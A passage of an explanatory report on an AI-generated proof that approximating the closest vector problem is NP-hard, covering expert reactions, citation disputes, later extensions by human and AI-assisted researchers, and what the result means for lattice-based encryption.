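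Peikert found the result's ingredients, such as Reed–Solomon codes, familiar, and did not regard it as "alien" mathematics. He thought its originality lay in the route from 3SAT to the nearest codeword problem, and he had not expected the theorem to be true. In his view, most earlier AI results had skilfully combined pieces already in place, whereas this was the first he could confidently call original from his own knowledge. He knows the related work well, as he and Bennett wrote one of the earlier papers that Hair and Sahai cite for using power sums in hardness proofs.

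Henry Yuen, the complexity theorist who had welcomed the lattice theorem because it needed no unproved conjecture, commented in more detail on the chapter about quantum games. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he presumed that its proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but said that this did not help him understand why the approach worked. He also complained that the manuscript explained routine preparations at length and then introduced the crucial idea without emphasis. Yuen had not yet looked at the other chapters, so his criticism of the writing does not apply to the lattice proof.

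SiliconANGLE reported that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, called the ten results "big news" and rated them above OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. Bloom had helped to verify that disproof, which OpenAI had sent privately to outside mathematicians. Nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. According to noze, Lean certificates replaced much of this outside checking in August.

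### Later papers as a further test

Hair and Sahai adapted OpenAI's construction to the shortest vector problem. They kept the tables, the anchors and the power sums, but allowed each table entry to be any element of a finite field instead of only 0 or 1. They therefore had to prove the main steps again under more general conditions, which tests the original proof much more than citing the theorem would.

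OpenAI's proof uses a Hankel determinant to recover the occupied columns of a table. In Hair and Sahai's version, the determinant has the row's nonzero entries as extra factors but is still not zero, so the method works even when the entries add up to zero. A basic flaw in OpenAI's use of these determinants would probably have been noticed there.

AI also did much of this work. Hair and Sahai suggested combining OpenAI's power sums with a technique from their own earlier paper, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex found a proof within a few hours. They say they then "carefully verified and refined all proof components". Their paper therefore provides a human check of a closely related argument, but not a separate line-by-line review of Chapter 7.

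The theorem also has support independent of OpenAI's manuscript. Song later proved hardness at larger factors, which implies hardness at $n^{1/400}$. Gao worked through Song's proof for graduate students, with assistance from GPT-6 Astra, and argued that every coordinate and equation can be computed in polynomial time. So even if OpenAI's Lean statement omits the running time, a written proof covers it for a stronger theorem.

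Anthropic's model Fable may provide another confirmation. Levent Alpoge reported that Fable had solved five of the ten problems, and that Fable and OpenAI's model had found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. By his account, Fable reached the lattice theorem with a different argument.

### Missing citations in two other chapters

In the week after the release, Scientific American reported that two of the ten results, the new bounds on sphere packing and the construction of a non-sofic group, used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. The article does not name the lattice chapter or quote any complaint about it.

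Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made the sphere-packing complaint. He said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He considered this effectively plagiarism, called the practice "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, made a milder complaint about the non-sofic group. He and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, but that the company had ignored them in its publicity. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the new result "creative and at the same time elementary". The article's headline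 says that "experts" allege research misconduct, which fits Miller's complaint much better than Fournier-Facio's.

The dispute was partly about how OpenAI described the problems. OpenAI originally wrote in its announcement that they had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio argued that the two earlier papers showed otherwise for non-sofic groups. OpenAI later changed the wording to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper that week.

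The original wording was defensible for the closest vector problem. Other researchers had found conditional results and simpler proofs since 2003, but none had proved a higher hardness factor without extra assumptions.

A Lean certificate cannot settle disputes over who had an idea first, because the kernel checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms. OpenAI had faced a similar problem in October 2025, when its vice president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in the literature. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

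### The missing failure rate

OpenAI acknowledged some failures but did not publish the number of attempts. Willison noted that nobody outside the company could tell how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that there was no control group. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI should at least have given the same problems to its existing model Sol, with a similar budget.

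These are serious objections to conclusions about Astra's ability. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a much more capable model than ten in a thousand. Without a comparison with other models, readers also cannot tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much came from choosing problems that any strong model might also have solved.

The objections do not weaken the theorem, because a valid proof remains valid even if the same model failed to prove something else. This differs from hiding unsuccessful drug trials, which is misleading because even a useless drug will seem to work in some trials by chance.

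Selection can still cause trouble when the checking is poor, because a model that produces thousands of plausible proofs will also produce some that are convincing but wrong, and a quick reading may miss some of them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). When a result has a complete Lean proof, the remaining danger is a faulty formal statement, so comparing it with the paper matters.

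The October release did include the number of problems tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. That rate cannot be applied to the August release, for which OpenAI chose a different and much smaller set of results.

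## How far have others extended the result?

Within four weeks of OpenAI's release, other researchers had raised the exponent in the CVP theorem from 1/400 to any value below 1/2, about as high as theorists expect it to go. Progress on the shortest vector problem was slower and came largely from methods independent of Astra.

### From 1/400 to 1/8

The first improvement needed no new mathematics. OpenAI's construction uses a field with about $N^{200}$ elements, where $N$ measures the size of the formula, but its soundness proof needs only about $2N^{39}$ evaluation points. By a rough calculation, a field with $N^{40}$ elements would be enough. The rank would then fall from about $N^{401}$ to $N^{81}$ while the gap stayed near $N$, so the exponent would rise to about 1/81. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert said that a model had reached 1/28 by changing only the parameters in the proof.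 He described this as something one could get by asking a model, and did not say who had done it.

Reaching an exponent of 1/8 required changing the proof itself. Zongmin Liu posted a preprint with exponents up to 1/8 on the repository Zenodo in August, and Zhao Song submitted a paper with the same range to Preprints.org on 11 August. Hair and Sahai credit both but give only the month for Liu's preprint, so it is unclear who was first. Peikert attributed this stage to people "pushing and prodding on the models", again without naming them.

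Song's first version keeps OpenAI's tables, anchors and equations and sharpens two estimates. Let $\kappa$ be the number of 1s above which a row counts as crowded, $m$ the number of variables and $T$ the highest power in the power sums. OpenAI's proof extended its recurrence one power sum at a time and had to clear a new denominator at each step, so it needed more than $2m\kappa^2T$ evaluation points. Song combines all the power sums in a single generating function and clears one denominator, so about $m(T+2\kappa^2)$ points are enough.

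The other estimate concerns the poles that appear when a root has the wrong bit at an anchor. A pole can be as weak as $1/\kappa$, and OpenAI's proof needed very high powers to expose such a pole in a single root. But weak poles are shared by several roots. If one root has a pole of strength 1/3, for example, at least two others share it, and the strengths in the group add up to at least 1. Song treats the group together, which reduces the highest power needed to about $m\kappa^2$.

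With a cutoff of about $N^k$, the field then needs only about $N^{2k+2}$ elements. The rank is about $N^{4k+5}$, and the gap for codes is about $N^{k-1}$:

| $k$ | Rank | Exponent for codes | Exponent for CVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $N^{13}$ | 1/13 | 1/26 |
| 10 | $N^{45}$ | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 100 | $N^{405}$ | 0.244 | 0.122 |
| Limit as $k$ grows | – | 1/4 | 1/8 |

### Who reached 1/2?

Peikert credited the next step to someone "who goes by the name of Mira on Twitter", whose identity he did not know. He said Mira kept prompting AI models until they proved hardness for every exponent below 1/2, a few days after the earlier improvements. But the episode's notes link this result to a paper by Song.

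The dates of Song's work are hard to reconcile. The Cryptology ePrint Archive received Song's paper on 11 August and lists a revision on 26 August. Also on 11 August, Song submitted the 1/8 version to Preprints.org, which describes the range between 1/8 and 1/2 as open. Yet Gao cites a 31-page manuscript of the stronger theorem with 7 August on its title page. Perhaps Song kept the date of an earlier draft and replaced the weaker theorem in the archive before the end of the month. Peikert's remark is the only evidence for Mira's part, and it doesn't establish whether Mira is Song or someone who found the result separately.

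Song proves that Euclidean GapCVP is NP-hard at factor $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for every fixed $\epsilon$ with $0 < \epsilon < 1/2$, where $n$ is the rank of the lattice. Song also proves that the nearest codeword problem and syndrome decoding for binary codes are NP-hard at factor $n^{1-\epsilon}$ for every fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, where $n$ is the length of the code. Both reductions are deterministic.

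### What changed in the argument

OpenAI's tables have about as many rows as columns, which limits the gap that any proof using them can establish. The intended solution puts one 1 in each row of the tables it uses. Even a solution with a 1 in every position would have only about $8q$ times as many 1s, where $q$ is the number of columns. Since $q$ is roughly the square root of the code's length, this layout cannot give an exponent above 1/2 for codes, or above 1/4 for CVP. A larger exponent requires tables with far more columns than rows.

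Song's final construction has such tables. Gao explained it for graduate students in October, beginning with the translation of the formula into quadratic equations. For a clause with parts $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false, the translation adds an unknown $u$ and requires

$$u = (1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2), \qquad u(1-\ell_3) = 0.$$

The unknown $u$ is 1 exactly when the first two parts are false, and the second equation then forces the third part to be true. Every unknown $x$ also satisfies $x^2 = x$, so it is 0 or 1. Gao's example formula, with five variables and three clauses, becomes fourteen equations in eight unknowns.

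An equation that is quadratic in the unknowns is linear in their products. The construction therefore has a table for each ordered pair of unknowns, whereas OpenAI's has one for each way of satisfying a clause. The linear equations alone would allow inconsistent products, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1x_2 = 0$. As in OpenAI's proof, power sums rule this out for solutions with few 1s.

With $v$ unknowns there are $(v+1)^2$ tables, because the constant 1 counts as an extra unknown. A column's label is now a list of $r$ field elements, so each table has $q^r$ columns but at most $q$ rows. If $S$ is the set of evaluation points, the code's length is

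$$n = (v+1)^2\, q^r\, |S|.$$

The soundness proof arranges the power sums in a matrix whose entries are polynomials in the evaluation point. At any particular point, the rank of this matrix (the number of its rows that are independent of one another) is at most the number of 1s that the solution has there. Two cases are possible, depending on a threshold $\kappa$:

- If the matrix of polynomials has rank at least $\kappa$, the rank may drop at individual points, but the degrees of the polynomials limit the total drop. The solution must then contain at least $\kappa(|S|-D)$ ones, where $D$ depends on those degrees.
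- If the rank is below $\kappa$, the power sums obey short recurrences, and the roots of these recurrences yield a satisfying assignment.

For an unsatisfiable formula, all solutions therefore fall under the first case. A satisfiable formula has a solution with at most $|S|(v+1)^2$ ones. If $|S|$ is at least $4D$, the ratio is at least $3\kappa/(4(v+1)^2)$. Song can bring $\kappa$ within a factor of $n^\epsilon$ of the code's length by taking $r$ large and $q$ a high power of $v$.

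The gap for codes can hardly grow further, because a word of length $n$ has at most $n$ ones. The gap for CVP is the square root of the gap for codes, so it approaches $\sqrt n$, where Aharonov and Regev's certificates make NP-hardness unlikely. Gao cites a refinement in which the certificates already work at $c\sqrt n$ for any constant $c$ above about $0.37$. Factors such as $\sqrt n/(\log n)^5$ still lie between the two results, since they eventually exceed $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for every fixed $\epsilon$.

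For codes, the known fast algorithm achieves almost the same approximation factor as in Song's theorem, so the problem goes from NP-hard to easy within a factor of $n^\epsilon$. CVP has no such sharp boundary, because its fast algorithms need far larger factors.

### Smaller lattices, but not small ones

Gao also reduced the size of the output. For a gap of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ in codes, or $n^{(1-\epsilon)/2}$ in lattices, Song's choice of parameters gives a length and rank of at most $v^{8/\epsilon^2+O(1/\epsilon)}$. Gao's version halves the leading term of the exponent, to $v^{4/\epsilon^2+O(1/\epsilon)}$, by using shorter recurrences, a more compact way of writing high powers and a free choice of evaluation points. Gao presents these sizes as bounds the construction achieves, not as the best possible. The method also extends to codes over any fixed finite field. GPT-6 Astra assisted Gao with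 the research and the writing.

For $\epsilon = 1/2$, Gao's rank is roughly $v^{32}$ and the CVP exponent is 1/4. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 three-part clauses has $v = 1{,}300$, so the rank is about $10^{100}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. OpenAI's construction would need a rank above $10^{1600}$ for a formula of that size and would give a much smaller CVP exponent. For $\epsilon = 1/10$, the CVP exponent rises to 0.45, but Gao's rank grows to about $v^{485}$, or $10^{1510}$ in the same example.

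### The shortest vector problem in Euclidean distance

Hair and Sahai point out that some cryptosystems are provably secure if it is hard in the worst case even to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within some factor. Hardness results for SVP are therefore closer to cryptography than results for CVP, and they are harder to prove.

An obvious way to turn a CVP instance into an SVP instance is to add the target to the basis. If a lattice point is close to the target, the difference between them is a short vector of the new lattice. But the original lattice may contain shorter vectors unrelated to the target. OpenAI's lattices, for example, always contain vectors such as (2, 0, ..., 0).

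The usual remedy is a locally dense lattice, whose nonzero vectors are all long but which has many points fairly close to one centre. Theorists attach it to the CVP instance so that any combination that leaves out the target is long, while there are enough points near the centre to match whatever solution the instance has. A random centre usually works, which is why the reductions from Ajtai's onwards were randomised.

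In March 2026, over four months before OpenAI's release, Wan proved that an explicitly constructed centre works for a candidate lattice that Huck Bennett and Peikert had built from Reed–Solomon codes in 2023. The proof uses Pierre Deligne's theorem on the Weil conjectures to count solutions of polynomial equations over finite fields. It showed that exact Euclidean SVP is NP-hard under deterministic reductions, as van Emde Boas had conjectured in 1981, and that the same holds for every approximation factor below $\sqrt2$.

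Wan (2026), in *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor*, extended the result in August by multiplying lattices together. The starting reduction produces lattices with these properties, for some number $k$ and a small $\epsilon$:

- In a YES case, some nonzero vector consists only of zeros and ones and has fewer than $(1+\epsilon)k$ ones.
- In a NO case, the sizes of the entries of every nonzero vector add up to at least $2k$.

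The tensor product of such a lattice with itself contains all products of pairs of its vectors and all sums of those products. In a YES case it has a vector of squared length below $(1+\epsilon)^2k^2$. Wan shows that in a NO case every nonzero vector has squared length at least $4k^2$, so the lengths differ by a factor of nearly 2. Further products raise the coefficient from 4 to 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on. Each product raises the rank to a higher power, so a fixed number of products gives any constant factor in polynomial time, but a number that grows with the input would make the lattice too large.

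Wan's first version claimed factors that grow with the rank. It relied on a published formula for tensor products that turned out to be false, and the second version includes a counterexample. Wan replaced the argument and dropped the claims about growing factors. ChatGPT helped with drafting and revising the proof.

### A polynomial factor for other norms

For $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 2$, the hardness results reach further. Hair and Sahai (2025) had proved SVP NP-hard within $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$ for every such $p$, using PCPs. This factor eventually falls below every fixed power of $n$. After OpenAI's release, Hair and Sahai combined Astra's encoding with a device from their own proof and obtained the factor $n^\epsilon$ for every

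$$\epsilon < \min\left\{\frac{p-2}{4p},\ \frac18\right\}.$$

The bound on the exponent is 1/12 for $p = 3$ and 1/8 for $p \ge 4$. It shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 2, the Euclidean case.

The reason is the rule that every row of OpenAI's global table must contain an odd number of 1s. A CVP instance can impose this rule through its target, but SVP has no target, so whole rows may be empty. For an unsatisfiable formula, Hair and Sahai can show that a nonzero solution has either very many nonzero entries in total or more than $T$ of them in every nonempty row. But it might have only one nonempty row, while the intended solution for a satisfiable formula has a single 1 in each of $R$ rows. The reduction has to ensure that a solution with one such crowded row is still longer than the intended solution.

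They use a Hadamard matrix, a square array of entries $+1$ and $-1$ whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Applied to each row of the tables, it spreads a single 1 evenly over many coordinates. Apart from a common factor, the intended solution then has length $R^{1/p}$, and a row with more than $T$ nonzero entries has length at least $\sqrt T$. With one of the parameter choices in the proof, $\sqrt T$ is about $2N^{10.5}$. For $p = 3$, the intended length $R^{1/3}$ is at most about $N^8$, so such a row is much longer. For $p = 2$, the intended length $\sqrt R$ is at least about $N^{11.5}$, so the bound no longer shows that such a row is longer.

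Larger values of $T$ would not help. The proof needs more than $T$ evaluation points to identify its polynomials, and the intended solution has at least one 1 for each point. $R$ is therefore always greater than $T$, so the crowded row may be too short in Euclidean distance, and a polynomial factor for Euclidean SVP needs another idea.

In November, Kudria and Luo (2026) found the same divide in *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding*. They studied versions of the problems with an extra promise that should make them easier. In unique SVP, every lattice vector that is not a multiple of the shortest one is longer than it by at least a given factor. In bounded distance decoding, the target is so close to the lattice that only one lattice point can be within the given distance. For $p > 2$, Kudria and Luo adapted the methods of OpenAI and of Hair and Sahai to prove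 hardness at polynomial factors.

For Euclidean distance, they used tensor products instead. They proved that unique SVP is NP-hard for every constant factor, whereas earlier results had reached only factors that tend to 1. They also proved that bounded distance decoding is NP-hard for every fixed fraction below one half of the lattice's minimum distance. All these theorems use randomised reductions. Kudria and Luo show that deterministic reductions for the Euclidean yes/no problems would imply that every problem in NP can be reformulated so that each YES instance has exactly one certificate, which nobody has proved.

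### Ideal lattices

Ideal lattices have extra algebraic symmetry because they come from ideals in number rings. An ideal is a subset of the ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. Cryptographers like ideal lattices because a few numbers can describe the whole lattice, but a problem that is hard for general lattices is not necessarily hard for ideal ones.

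In September, Martin (2026, *NP-Hardness of Ideal Lattice Problems*) gave a deterministic reduction that turns any lattice into an ideal lattice of the same rank. Up to rotation and scaling, the new lattice approximates the original as closely as desired. The reduction represents the original lattice by a symmetric matrix and builds a number ring from one of the matrix's eigenvalues. In Martin's two-dimensional example, the ring consists of the numbers $a + b\sqrt{34}$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers.

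The hardness results then carry over with the same factors, $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for CVP (from Song) and $\sqrt2$ for SVP (from Wan). The reduction should also carry over Wan's later result, which holds for every constant factor. Martin concludes that the general tools of algebraic number theory do not make ideal lattices easier than others. However, the reduction does not work for a ring chosen in advance, so an attack could still exploit a particular ring's features.

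Results for particular rings exist, but they concern exact problems. *Exact CVP Is NP-Complete for Principal Cyclotomic Ideals* (Liu, Feng and Pan, 2026) covers ideals with a single generator in the rings of whole-number polynomials modulo $y^d+1$, where $d$ is a power of two. In its reduction, the squared distance is a known number $\Delta$ in YES cases and at least $\Delta+4$ in NO cases, which leaves no useful gap for approximation. *Euclidean SVP is NP-hard for Cyclic Lattices* (2026) proves hardness for lattices that stay the same when all coordinates shift by one place.

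### When the shortest vector is very short

The time needed for SVP can also depend on the length $d$ of the vector sought. If $d$ is small, searching all whole-number vectors up to that length takes about $(dn)^{O(d^2)}$ time in the Euclidean case. In 1999, Rod Downey, Michael Fellows, Alexander Vardy and Geoff Whittle asked whether the power of $n$ must grow with $d$. An algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of $n$ times some function of $d$ would be much faster for large $n$. W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that no such algorithm exists, much as NP-hardness is the standard evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm.

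Hirahara, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems*, proved in November that SVP is W[1]-hard to approximate within every constant factor, in every finite $\ell_p$ norm and under deterministic reductions. They proved the same for finding the lightest nonzero codeword of a linear code. Their method comes from work on locally dense lattices and does not use Astra's encoding. Venkatesan Guruswami and Xuandi Ren, who had just proved the result for codes by a different method, mentioned a more efficient reduction found by GPT-6 but left it out because they had not carefully verified it. Hirahara and colleagues obtained essentially the same efficiency with a short proof of their own.

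The table lists the main results. In the factors, $\epsilon$ stands for any fixed positive number, within the limits given above.

| Problem | Norm | Hardness factor | Authors | Date | Uses OpenAI's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVP | Euclidean | $n^{1/400}$ | OpenAI | 1 August 2026 | – |
| CVP | Euclidean | $n^{1/28}$ | Unnamed; recounted by Peikert | August 2026 | Yes |
| CVP | Euclidean | $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$ | Zongmin Liu; Song | August 2026 | Yes |
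| CVP | Euclidean | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ | Song; "Mira", according to Peikert | August 2026 | Yes, with a new encoding |
| Nearest codeword | Hamming | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ | Song | August 2026 | Yes, with a new encoding |
| SVP | Euclidean | Below $\sqrt2$ | Wan | March 2026 | No |
| SVP | Every finite $\ell_p$ | Every constant | Wan | August 2026 | No |
| SVP | $\ell_p$, $p>2$ | $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$ | Hair and Sahai | 2025 | No |
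| SVP | $\ell_p$, $p>2$ | $n^\epsilon$ | Hair and Sahai | 2026, after OpenAI's release | Yes |
| Unique SVP (randomised) | Euclidean | Every constant | Kudria and Luo | November 2026 | No |
| Unique SVP (randomised) | $\ell_p$, $p>2$ | $n^\epsilon$ | Kudria and Luo | November 2026 | Yes |
| CVP, ideal lattices | Euclidean | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ | Martin | September 2026 | Through Song |
| SVP, ideal lattices | Euclidean | $\sqrt2$ | Martin | September 2026 | No |
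| CVP, principal cyclotomic ideals | Euclidean | Exact only | Liu and colleagues | August 2026 | No |
| SVP, W[1]-hardness | Every finite $\ell_p$ | Every constant | Hirahara and colleagues | November 2026 | No |

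## What does the theorem mean for the security of lattice-based encryption?

The theorem neither proves any lattice-based encryption scheme secure nor weakens one. These schemes rely on the hardness of related problems on random lattices, at larger approximation factors where theorists do not expect NP-hardness. The theorem may still offer some informal reassurance that those problems are hard, though how much is debatable.

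### Learning with errors

Most lattice-based encryption rests on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to recover secret whole numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. An example in 科学なるほど新聞's *格子暗号（量子コンピュータでも解くのが難しいとされる「格子の問題」を使う暗号）とは？* (2026), a Japanese explainer, has the secret numbers $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The last column below adds a step that real schemes take:

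| Published equation | Correct right-hand side | Error | Published right-hand side modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+3b=14$ | 13 | +1 | 3 |
| $a+4b=13$ | 14 | −1 | 2 |
| $3a+b=9$ | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| $5a+2b=15$ | 16 | −1 | 4 |

Without the errors, the first two equations would be enough to find $a$ and $b$. With the errors, solving them gives $a = 3.4$ and $b = 2.4$, which is wrong but close. Real schemes prevent such close answers by working modulo a fixed number $q$, which means keeping only remainders after division by $q$. With $q = 11$, the same two equations give $a = 10$ and $b = 9$, which is far from the secret.

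Someone could still try all 121 pairs of remainders and find that only (2, 3) comes within 1 of the right-hand side in all four equations. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and even the smallest version of the NIST standard ML-KEM has 512.

Regev also turned LWE into a public-key encryption scheme. The equations are the public key, and $a$ and $b$ are the secret key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. The second and third, for example, add up to $4a+5b = 0$ modulo 11. To send 0, the sender transmits this sum unchanged. To send 1, the sender first adds 5, about half of 11, to the right-hand side. The recipient calculates $4\cdot2+5\cdot3 = 23$, which is 1 modulo 11, and compares it with the right-hand side received. If that is 0, the difference is 1, which is closer to 0 than to 5, so the bit is 0. If it is 5,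 the difference is 4, which is closer to 5, so the bit is 1. With enough unknowns, an eavesdropper without the secret key cannot tell the two cases apart unless LWE is easy.

LWE is a special case of the closest vector problem. In the example, each choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a list of four correct right-hand sides. These lists, together with all lists that differ from them by multiples of 11, form a lattice of rank 4. The published list (3, 2, 9, 4) is the target, and the nearest lattice point is (2, 3, 9, 5), at distance $\sqrt3$. Finding that point reveals the secret. LWE differs from general CVP because its lattice is random and its target is guaranteed to be unusually close to the lattice. The guaranteed closeness makes LWE a form of bounded distance decoding.

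### Short integer solutions and the NIST standards

A related problem, short integer solutions (SIS), uses only the coefficients, which in the example are the pairs (2, 3), (1, 4), (3, 1) and (5, 2). The task is to find small whole-number weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the pairs zero modulo $q$. Three times the first pair plus the fourth is (11, 11), so the weights 3, 0, 0 and 1 are a solution.

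Applying the same weights to the right-hand sides gives $3\cdot3+4 = 13$, or 2 modulo 11. The unknowns cancel, which leaves only a combination of the errors. This combination is small because the weights and errors are small. Anyone who can find short enough solutions to SIS can therefore distinguish LWE equations from equations with random right-hand sides. Cryptographers use SIS mainly for digital signatures and hash functions.

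NIST finalised two lattice standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use Module-LWE, a structured form of LWE, and ML-DSA also relies on a module form of SIS. The unknowns come in blocks of 256, and each block holds the coefficients of a polynomial, so one equation between polynomials stands for 256 ordinary equations. A square system with 512 unknowns normally has 262,144 independent coefficients, but in ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, four polynomials with 1,024 coefficients in total determine all of them.

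In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA is less common because signatures are less urgent. An attacker can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but cannot use that computer to forge a signature in the past. By December 2026, 73 per cent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, according to company figures quoted in *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026).

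### From worst-case lattices to random keys

A scheme generates its keys at random, so it needs a problem that is hard for almost all random instances. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that lattices can provide such a problem. He proved that a program that solves random instances of SIS could also solve certain approximation problems on every lattice, including the hardest.

In outline, the modern version of his argument has four steps:

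1. Take any lattice and some fairly long vectors in it. Choose many random lattice points and blur each one by adding a random displacement. If the displacements are large enough, the blurred points are spread almost evenly through space.
2. Use the long vectors to divide space into small cells, and label each blurred point with the position of its cell modulo $q$. The labels are then almost perfectly random, so they form a random instance of SIS.
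3. Give the labels to the program, which returns small weights with which they cancel.
4. Combine the points with the same weights. The long parts cancel, leaving a lattice vector made up only of displacements and rounding errors, which is shorter than the vectors at the start.

Repeating these steps produces shorter and shorter vectors, down to a limit. The displacements have to be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the vectors the procedure is meant to find, and combining them increases their length by roughly another factor of $\sqrt n$. The resulting vectors are therefore at most about $n$ times as long as the shortest possible.

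Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE. His paper, reposted as *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024), shows that a fast algorithm for LWE would give fast quantum algorithms for GapSVP, the yes/no form of the shortest vector problem, and SIVP, the problem of finding $n$ independent lattice vectors that are all short. The reduction uses a quantum computer, so it doesn't show that fast classical algorithms would follow. Regev listed finding a classical reduction as a main open question, and Peikert found one for GapSVP in 2009.

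The factor in both reductions is about $n/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the errors divided by $q$. An encryption scheme must keep $\alpha$ small enough for the recipient to read the bit. Adding up $m$ equations makes the errors grow by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, and the total has to stay well below $q/2$. Regev's scheme uses roughly $n$ equations, so $\alpha$ is about $1/\sqrt n$ and the factor is $n^{1.5}$. Peikert's reduction from GapSVP needs a modulus of at least $2^{n/2}$, which raises the number of equations to about $n^2$, so $\alpha$ falls to about $1/n$ and the factor becomes $n^2$. In November 2026, Anthropic released a paper that, according to its title, gives public-key encryption from GapSVP within a factor of about $n$, also with a classical reduction.

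The table compares these factors at rank 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Factor | Value at $n = 1{,}000$ | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{0.49}$ | 30 | CVP is NP-hard (Song) |
| $\sqrt n$ | 32 | NP-hardness would imply NP = coNP |
| $n$ | 1,000 | Starting point for SIS and for Anthropic's encryption result |
| $n^{1.5}$ | 32,000 | Starting point for LWE encryption, with Regev's quantum reduction |
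| $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Starting point for LWE encryption, with Peikert's classical reduction |
| $2^{n\log\log n/\log n}$ | $10^{100}$ | A fast randomised algorithm exists |

### Why the theorem does not reach these reductions

A proof that encryption is as hard to break as 3SAT would need a chain of reductions from 3SAT to the encryption scheme. One part now runs from 3SAT to CVP at factors just below $\sqrt n$, and another runs from GapSVP at factors of $n$ or more to random instances of LWE. Nobody has connected the two, and improving the exponent in OpenAI's theorem cannot do so. Aharonov and Regev's certificates also apply to GapSVP, so an NP-hardness proof at the factors that cryptography needs would make NP equal coNP. In a survey of lattice problems, Regev described polynomial factors as particularly important because the constructions that followed Ajtai's depend on them.

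The two parts of the chain also concern different problems. A fast algorithm for CVP gives one for SVP with the same factor and rank. The method doubles one basis vector and finds the point of the resulting sparser lattice nearest to the original basis vector. Their difference is a nonzero vector of the original lattice. Repeating this for each basis vector and keeping the shortest difference solves SVP, because a shortest vector has an odd coefficient on at least one basis vector. With the basis (2, 1) and (3, 1), for example, doubling the first vector gives the lattice generated by (4, 2) and (3, 1). The point (3, 1) is one of the four nearest to (2, 1), and their difference (1, 0) is a shortest vector.

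CVP is at least as hard as SVP, so a proof that CVP is hard does not show that SVP is hard, and the theorem would not transfer to GapSVP even if the factors matched. The best NP-hardness result for Euclidean SVP is still Wan's, which covers constant factors. Hair and Sahai reached polynomial factors in $\ell_p$ norms with $p>2$, but measuring the same vectors in the Euclidean norm can change the ratio of their lengths by up to $n^{(p-2)/(2p)}$. The proved gap is smaller than $n^{(p-2)/(4p)}$, so the change of norm can eliminate it.

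NP-hardness also guarantees only that some instances are hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, discusses Heuristica, one of five possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Heuristica, NP problems have hard instances but are easy on average, and encryption is impossible. OpenAI's theorem would still be true there. The worst-case reductions rule out lattice problems being easy on average only if GapSVP or SIVP is hard at the larger approximation factors.

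### Structured lattices and actual key sizes

OpenAI's reduction and Song's improved version produce lattices that lack the algebraic symmetry of those in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin's reduction to ideal lattices comes only slightly closer to the standards, because it does not work when the number ring is fixed in advance, as it is in the standards. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks on the standards ignore this symmetry and treat the lattices as general ones. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 does exploit the symmetry, but only at sizes far larger than those in use.

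Even a perfect chain of reductions would not determine how long a key should be. Peikert pointed out on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that worst-case reductions usually increase the dimension, for example from $n$ to $10n$. At that rate, the reduction would guarantee only that breaking random instances of dimension 512 is at least as hard as solving worst-case problems of dimension 51, which an ordinary computer can do.

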